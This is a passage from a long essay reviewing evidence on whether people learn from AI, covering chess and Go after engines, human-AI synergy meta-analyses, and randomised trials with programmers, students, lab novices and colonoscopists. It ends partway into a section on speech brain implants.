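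Writers often cite centaur chess without saying when it stopped working. In February 2024, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* still presented it as a model for military planning, arguing that a human and an engine together play better than either could alone. That same month, Marginal Revolution wrote that engines had for years been too strong for such pairing to make sense. *AI in Chess* dates the end of the centaur era to about 2014, but this is hard to confirm. The human partner therefore stopped adding strength sometime between 2008 and the early 2020s, most likely during the 2010s.

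Chess ratings help to explain why. The expected score of a player rated d points below an opponent, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, compared the best programs that players could get with the best human ratings. The programs reached 2872, the highest human figure in the study, in 2006. Stockfish, a leading program, has since passed 3550, while Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, had a rating of 2851. With a gap of 700 points the formula gives Carlsen 1.7 points from a hundred games, nearly all of them from draws. (Programs earn their ratings mostly against one another, so the comparison is approximate.)

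A player can still help a stronger program by recognising the positions it misjudges. But if the player overrules the program five times and is right only once, overruling helps only if that one success gains more than the four mistakes lose. A player who knows this will stop overruling, and the team will then play exactly as the program would.

A program has since taken over the job of choosing between programs. Marginal Revolution quotes a report on a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of its chess AI, AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and switches to another when one gets stuck. The combined system beat AlphaZero playing alone. People may have kept a role for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. An interview in ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes research into openings as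 joint work between person and engine, but it also promotes a database of correspondence games and does not compare such teams with engines working alone.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, and free programs of similar strength followed in 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They had a later program, KataGo, choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after each choice. The quality of the human move is

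quality = 100 − (win chance after KataGo's move − win chance after the human move)

If KataGo's move gives a 54 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 51, the quality of the professional's move is 97. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues took the number of the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the database and subtracted it from 60. A game that first differs at move 12 scores 48, and one that differs sooner scores higher.

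The quality of players' moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Novelty rose too, although playing a new move gets harder every year as the database of games grows. The table gives average move quality in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
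| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so gains of 0.6 percentage points per move could add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who had not improved.

New moves used to be clearly worse than others, but now they are almost as good. But each game has only one first new move, and on these figures such moves account directly for about 3 per cent of the total improvement. They may have led to better play later in the game. The data don't show that novelty caused the improvement, however, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open.

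Professionals might simply have memorised the machine's moves. About 40 per cent of all the human moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) points to a steep rise in such matches from 2017, which suggests copying. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this explanation. Quality still rose when they left out every move that matched KataGo's. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a new sequence, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the machine's line, when a memorised sequence no longer helps. Novelty still rose among moves that differed from KataGo's, and it hardly changed when they added 600,000 machine moves to the database as if people had played them before AlphaGo.

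These tests rule out memorised sequences as the whole explanation, but they are less able to rule out subtler kinds of copying. A player may have learned a move that another program prefers and KataGo ranks second. A player may also have memorised a pattern in one corner and used it on a board that is new everywhere else, though this is close to what people ordinarily mean by learning.

The best evidence that AI caused the improvement comes from players who could not use it. Bilalić and colleagues describe another study by Shin's group, which found that professionals doing military service in South Korea, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Bilalić and colleagues also cite Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two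 percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. Players had already seen AlphaGo win in 2016, so they seem to have learned much more from practising with a program than from watching one play.

Professionals may also have learned to handle more complicated positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) treats the board as a network of stone groups and disputed areas, with stronger links between those whose fates depend more on each other. It measures tension by the network's largest eigenvalue, a number that grows when many parts depend on each other at once. For example, two groups joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, and three groups all joined to one another by such links have a tension of 2w. When tension is high, a player can't settle one area without disturbing others.

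Tension in professional Go games was higher after 2016 than before, but the rise began around 2008. Something other than Go programs, perhaps online play, probably started it. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals had little to learn from that program. According to Bilalić and colleagues, it was rated about 2000 even shortly before AlphaGo, when the best human was rated nearly 4000. Higher tension also doesn't imply greater skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. Human error rates still climb through the middle of the game as fights accumulate, while those of engines stay low.

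The changes look smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in how games begin. This is compatible with Shin's results, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, and a player can begin conventionally and do something new at move 15. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reasonably concludes that a burst of novelty need not last. It adds that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was falling long before AlphaGo, as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones.

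Players also followed authority before they had machines. In 1996 the great master Go Seigen criticised the eighth move of a popular opening, and professionals dropped it although it had been winning a respectable share of games. AI may be a better authority, but if everybody consults it, the range of play can still narrow, even as individuals abandon traditional moves. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of an online chess platform, found that the variety of openings fell as players gained experience with AI analysis.

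### Why chess masters gained less

Chess had no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish to grade 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level know by heart. The best players improved steadily. Their accuracy rose along with the strength of the best programs (a correlation of 0.75), but any two things that grow over the same decades will correlate. The young players improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together, and the study can't separate their effects.

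AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and had a strikingly different style, but it made no visible difference to how accurately the best players chose their moves. Carlsen said in 2019 that its influence had made him "a very different player", and he went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020. Yet as measured by Stockfish, his play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but less accurate than at his peak in 2012 and 2013. Accuracy may not capture the whole benefit, because a surprising move can beat a human opponent even if it is slightly less accurate.

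Chess most likely differed from Go because chess players could already learn from excellent engines. The top chess engines were about 200 rating points ahead of people before AlphaZero appeared. In Go, the best program went from about 2,000 points behind the best human to more than 1,000 ahead. If this explanation is right, people learn most from a machine soon after it passes them, and much less from its later improvements.

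### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Professionals who practise with an engine can see which moves it rates highest but have to guess why. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves directly from its network. The network represents each position as thousands of numbers, and Schut and colleagues looked for directions in the space of these numbers that correspond to concepts, much as Carter and Nielsen found a direction for "bolder" for their font tool. Carter and Nielsen started with fonts that people had already sorted into bold and not bold, but nobody knew in advance what AlphaZero's concepts were.

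The search therefore used AlphaZero's own planning. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on the best. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen line, z⁺, with those along a rejected line, z⁻, and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the concept, a list with one number for each activation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. Minimising this sum makes most of the numbers zero, so the concept uses only a few features. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected one. A list of zeros would satisfy this trivially, so it must also be excluded. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a computer cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Schut and colleagues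 added more rejected lines that branched off at later moves, to make accidental solutions less likely.

Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, then trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. The concept passed only if the weaker version learned more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

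The novelty filter kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the candidates that remained, so fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates passed both filters. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play could pass the novelty filter, so a high score does not prove that an idea was unknown to people.

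Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first attempted one set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and finally attempted a new set. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

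| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the black king's defences just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

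All the grandmasters improved, but the evidence is limited. Almost half of the total gain came from the first grandmaster. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for whole-number changes with that many rises and falls. The average gain is still more than twice 0.32, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

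A more serious problem is that the study had no control group. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the gain may have come from practice, from an easier second set, or from learning that the answer would probably look strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility but think players this strong are less prone to it. They did run such a control for their artificial student, using random positions, and the same design would have worked for people, though world champions have little time to spare. They call the study a proof of concept.

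The study also did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas later or used them in tournament games. Carlsen's record suggests that admiring AlphaZero's ideas need not raise a champion's measured accuracy. It is also unclear whether anyone acquired a concept in Carter and Nielsen's sense, since even Schut and colleagues struggled to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Learning concepts from machines may get harder as systems improve. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts from the early layers of a grandmaster-strength network with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength, with only 50 to 65 per cent.

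### From board games to other work

The main prediction of the machines-only view came true in both games. Machines kept improving until human help was worthless, and in Go they passed people so quickly that there was hardly any time for a partnership. But Go professionals now play better than their predecessors did, which supports the new-tools view's claim that people can learn from AI, though not its larger hope that they will use what they learn to go beyond the machine. The modified-brain view has not been tested, because nobody has played serious chess with an implant. Even so, the end of the centaurs supports Hanson's argument about a chip in the head, since a player whose implant supplied Stockfish's moves would play exactly as well as Stockfish.

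Chess and Go are unusually favourable to machines. The rules never change and both players see the whole board, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself. Licklider wanted people to set goals and computers to do the routine work, but in both games the rules already set the goal. A hospital manager still has to decide how to weigh shorter waiting lists against safer operations, which a program cannot learn from self-play.

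The clear score also helps people learn. A Go professional can use a program to get a reliable evaluation of any move in seconds, hundreds of times a day. A teacher or diplomat learning from AI would often wait years to find out whether its advice was good, and might never know. The improvement in Go may therefore be close to the best that people can expect from learning with AI.

Go professionals also had a strong reason to practise, because they still earned their living by beating other people. Chess and Go tournaments ban outside help from computers because audiences come to see people play. A company designing a bridge has no such reason to exclude computers, and its engineers may have less reason to learn from them.

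## Experiments on people who work and learn with AI

If an engineer produces better designs with an AI assistant, the assistant might still do just as well or better alone, and she might design no better than before once it is taken away. To find out whether AI helps people, researchers compare people who have it with people who don't. To look for human-AI synergy, they must also test the AI by itself. To find out whether people have become more able, they must remove the AI and compare its former users with people who never had it.

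Only the last comparison tests cognitive transformation, because a lasting change in how someone thinks should still show without the AI. A fair test should take away the AI but allow tools such as paper, which a person who has learned algebra still needs to solve a long equation.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

The best-known evidence on synergy between people and AI is already dated. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them must have used AI older than ChatGPT. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 results in all.

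Some experiments counted correct answers and others rated quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common unit, Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the pairs − average score of the better partner alone) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary, and J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. The average g was −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score 2.3 points less than the better partner working alone. The pairs did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, though there were signs that journals had favoured studies with this result.

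Two tasks from a single study show how pairing people with AI can improve or worsen performance. Both tasks used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The two would then disagree on 48 per cent of the hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI would settle 69 per cent of those disagreements correctly, but the actual pairs settled only about 60 per cent correctly. In the bird task, exactly one partner would be right on 36 per cent of the pictures. People who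 always trusted themselves would be right on 61 per cent of those pictures, while the actual pairs were right on about 86 per cent.

The rest of the collection follows the same pattern. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by an average g of 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The shortfall resembles what happened to centaur chess teams once engines were far enough ahead of human players. Explaining the AI's advice or stating how confident it was made no significant difference.

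The effect also depended on the type of task. It was negative when pairs chose among fixed options (−0.27) and may have been positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). But only 34 of the 370 results concerned creative work, and the interval for that estimate, from −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) nevertheless presented creative work as the promising area.

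The method also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because chance affects every measured score and picking the partner that scored higher tends to pick one that was lucky. A more important limit is that in over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave each partner a different part of the job in advance, and their results were too uncertain to show a gain or a loss. Researchers had therefore hardly tested the arrangement Licklider proposed in 1960, in which people and computers do different work.

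The average of −0.23 reflects the tasks that researchers happened to choose and the AI they had at the time, so it does not estimate how a person would do with a model from 2026. The pattern behind it is more likely to last. AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023, so cases like the hotel reviews are probably more common now and cases like the birds less common.

### The reply about learning

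In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback about the right answers. A person who sees thirty hotel reviews and never finds out which were fake, for example, cannot learn where the AI goes wrong. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback, and none varied the feedback to measure its effect.

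In the latest version of Berger and colleagues' analysis, from August 2026, average synergy (g) was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak. The contrast was sharper among studies that also explained the AI's advice, where average synergy was −0.31 in those without feedback and 0.30 in those with it. The researchers estimate a 97 per cent probability that feedback helps in such cases.

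This is a reasonable account of why explanations had seemed useless. An explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But the 0.30 figure rests on only 24 results, and studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways from studies that didn't. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

The learning they describe is also narrower than cognitive transformation. In three studies for which they had trial-by-trial results, people learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely when signals guided them. Following the AI more closely brings a human-AI pair up to the AI's level but not above it, and a person can learn to trust a program's judgments of hotel reviews without learning anything about the reviews themselves.

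### Programmers and laboratory novices

More recent trials have mostly dropped the comparison with AI alone, so they can show only whether people do better with AI than without it. Even this is hard to judge from experience. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised METR trial with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers listed tasks that needed doing on their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

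The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent, but it had lengthened them by 19 per cent. The conditions were hard for an AI assistant, because the programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models. The programmers' mistaken beliefs are the more lasting finding, because many claims about the benefits of AI rely on what its users report.

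In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

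Leaving out those tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with it and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47 per cent. If she keeps the tenth job out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed up these programmers by early 2026, and the refusals support this, though they also show how much people disliked working without it. Time saved may also be the wrong measure, because people who have AI take on different work. For that reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in a separate survey how much more value they produced with AI.

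Novices have more to gain from advice than experts do, but laboratory work also takes manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The AI group had the leading models of summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added near the end. Over eight weeks, participants tried, without being taught how, to complete a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

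Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. The trial's designers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent learned to grow human cells to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6.

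Participants' chat records show that the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got the details wrong when people had to choose pieces of DNA, and novices couldn't tell. As with the hotel reviews, people had to judge advice from an adviser more knowledgeable than they were. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to hold the equipment. Later models make fewer mistakes about DNA, so a trial today might well find a larger effect.

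### Taking the AI away

The first large trial to give people a chatbot and then take it away took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, it involved nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third used GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers.

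*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises the results. Pupils in the chat window group scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam that followed, which they took without AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) concluded that pupils had used the program as a "crutch". The hints largely removed the harm. That is good news about design, but it is a modest achievement for a tutor, since it only brought pupils back to roughly where they would have been without AI.

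Programmers learning something new showed a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned AI to developers who had to use an unfamiliar programming library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the trial had 52 developers, that those who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower on a test without it, and that AI had saved them no significant amount of time. They were worse at understanding the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding mistakes in the code. Anthropic, which presented the trial as its own research, pointed out that people need these skills to supervise AI. A company that lets its junior developers learn this way could therefore lose its ability to check AI's work while giving AI more of the work to do.

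Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with GPT-5 on 1,222 American adults. In the first, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems without AI, while the control group solved 74 per cent. The true gap is probably smaller, because they excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but not those in the AI group who had copied the AI's answers.

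The second experiment fixed this by adding a test at the start. People then worked through 11 fraction problems, and half had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the solutions. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three problems. The group that had used the AI solved 71 per cent of these, and the other group solved 77 per cent. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

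Adults don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had practised more, and some of the AI group may have lost the will to try. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8 per cent of the final questions, compared with 1 per cent in the control group. It also skipped more in the first experiment (20 per cent against 11), but in the second the difference could have been chance. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to persevere once the work became harder. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

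How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results do not show that hints are harmless. The few who had access and never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, although neither group had any help. That difference must be due to chance or to the kind of person who chooses not to use an AI, and either could also explain much of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

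### Why some students learned more

A randomised trial at Middlebury College in Vermont had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, mostly GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the control group scored 56.3 per cent and the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

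These gains are small in absolute terms. The later test had ten questions, so 3.9 points is about two-fifths of one question, and a difference that size would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which could account for about a fifth of the early gain, but nobody broke them in the second session. The AI group's unaided essays a week later were also somewhat better, so the results point consistently towards more learning.

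Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs to see who had gained. Most users had asked the AI to explain things, and they kept their advantage. Those who only had it write for them handed in much better essays on the day, but a week later they did no better than the control group. This agrees with common sense, but only 9 per cent of users, about six students, used the AI this way.

The students at Middlebury knew they would be tested and would earn more if they did well. Most of Liu's participants had no such reason to learn, and most of them asked for answers. The tasks also differed. People can learn what carbon capture is from a good explanation, but they get better at fractions mainly through practice.

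The two groups at Middlebury also studied for the same amount of time, whereas students who use AI at home may study for less. If AI helps a student learn 20 per cent more per hour but she studies for only 70 per cent as long, she learns 84 per cent (1.2 × 0.7) of what she would have learned without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* suggests that something like this is happening. It analysed millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared and found that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study is observational and compares problems that AI could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work, so its findings depend on nothing else having changed between them.

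Taken together, the trials don't support a general claim that AI makes people learn less. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other randomised experiments and found that people who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it. Many of those experiments used a specially designed tutor, so the average is better evidence of what AI can do for learning than of what ordinary chatbots usually do.

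Contractor and Reyes also review six experiments that provide better evidence about methods. These randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI. In four, people learned more when the researchers steered them towards working with the AI instead of handing it the task. The gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and the largest came from a fixed sequence of prompts. The other two found no difference in test scores. In one of those, written advice stopped students from pasting in whole questions but didn't raise their exam results.

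A smaller obstacle can also change how often people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked a simulated AI for help more often when asking was easier. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and it mattered more how much of the reasoning they had still done themselves than how often they had asked. This last comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a designer could make help slightly harder to get and let people decide when to use it.

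An AI tutor can be at least as good as a human one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a randomised trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, in which 165 British pupils got help with mathematics by text chat. Pupils helped by the AI went on to solve 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who had only human tutors. In interviews, several of the human tutors said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the model. These are only self-reports, but they are closer to Carter and Nielsen's hope than the pupils' scores are.

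Whether people learn from ordinary use of AI at work may depend on how experienced they are. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 trial by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers became better at drafting without AI after a period of using it, while junior ones did not. A senior lawyer can see why the AI's draft is better or worse than her own, which a junior lawyer may not be able to do.

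### Doctors after a year with AI

Most of these trials show people learning less than they could have. Losing an existing skill is a different harm, and the best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer.

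*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. If this was a loss of skill, it happened very fast. But the study was observational and retrospective, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, once a centre had AI, staff might have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas and examined the others without it.

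In a longer Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers planned the comparison in advance but did not randomise the order of the phases, which was the same for every doctor. The table gives the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

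| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors did almost the same in the last phase as in the first. The AI had helped them while it was on, but they learned nothing measurable from it. Without the adjustment, they seem to have kept about half of their gain, because their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were more growths to find. The experienced doctors neither improved nor got worse.

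This is a better study of lasting effects than the Polish one because it covers years and adjusts for more of what changed, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. The inexperienced doctors were getting more practice throughout, which could have hidden some decline. A small retrospective study had a more hopeful result. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better later when working independently. In a group that small, one or two talented trainees could produce that result.

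The evidence that AI erodes an expert's existing skill is thin. The detection program was also unlikely to improve anyone's skill, because it marks a spot on the screen without showing which features revealed the growth. A doctor can follow the marks for years without learning to spot those growths unaided.

### What this means for new ways of thinking

Nobody in these trials was taught a new concept that AI had helped to invent. The pupils practised school mathematics, the developers learned a library that other programmers already knew, and the doctors looked for growths that doctors already searched for without AI. Where AI helped, it taught existing ideas more effectively or did the work itself. The good result at Middlebury therefore only partly supports the new-tools view, by showing that people can learn from AI and remember some of what they learned a week later.

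The bad results don't refute the view either, because a chat window that supplies answers is a tool for outsourcing. The trials do count against the assumption that people who work beside a capable AI will absorb what it knows. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which people did better whenever they had the AI, but their accuracy before each session's help did not detectably improve. The Norwegian doctors are another example, and they had far more practice with AI than anyone in the classroom trials.

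Victor's comparison with a car fits these cases fairly well. Whether a tool works like a car or a bicycle seems to depend on its design and on whether the user has a reason to learn. In the Turkish school, hints did less harm than answers. The Go professionals and the Middlebury students had a reason to learn. An office worker who will still have the AI tomorrow has no such reason, and her employer would usually rather get her report sooner than have her learn from writing it. If most people use AI in offices like that, the new-tools view may be true only of those who study with it deliberately.

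The study in which grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero came closer to testing transformation than any of these trials, but it had no control group. Researchers could test the font tool in a controlled experiment by randomly assigning student designers to three groups. One group would use the tool for a month, the second would spend the same time with ordinary software and a short lesson on emboldening letters, and the third would have only the ordinary software. Some weeks later, everyone would draw a bold version of an unfamiliar typeface by hand.

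If the first group protected the holes in the letters better than the third, they would have learned the principle from the tool without anyone stating it, which Victor doubted they could do. If they also did better than the second group, they would have learned something from the tool that a teacher with the same principle in mind could not teach them. A control that the designers had built themselves, from examples they had chosen, would be a harder and more interesting test, because there might be no lesson to compare it with. The researchers would have to ask the designers what they now noticed in a letter that they had not before, and then find out whether noticing it helped them draw.

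## Clinical trials of brain implants

The modified-brain view expects devices to change people's brains, but the evidence on such devices comes from very few people. Only about a hundred people had received implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) by October 2026, according to the founder of a rival company quoted in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). Implant makers test their devices only on people with severe medical conditions, so the trials mainly show how well an implant can restore speech or the use of a computer.

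### From nerve signals to a sentence

The most thoroughly documented speech implant belongs to Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Few people can understand his speech, but his brain still sends the signals that would move his lips and tongue. He joined BrainGate, an academic trial, in 2023 at age 45. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

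Surgeons placed four small arrays, each with 64 needle-like electrodes, in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When a neuron near an electrode fires, it produces a brief pulse of voltage called a spike. The equipment measures the voltage 30,000 times a second, filters out slow changes, and records a spike whenever the signal dips to 4.5 times its typical size. For each interval of 10 to 20 milliseconds, it counts the spikes and measures the signal's power at each of the 256 electrodes, producing 512 numbers.

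A neural network turns these numbers into guesses about speech sounds. To train it, researchers showed Harrell sentences on a screen and recorded his brain while he tried to say them, so they knew which sounds went with which signals. Every 80 milliseconds the network gives a probability for each sound in English. A language model then looks for a likely sentence among more than 125,000 words. In simplified form, it picks the sentence with the highest score:

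score = log P(signals | sentence) + λ log P(sentence)

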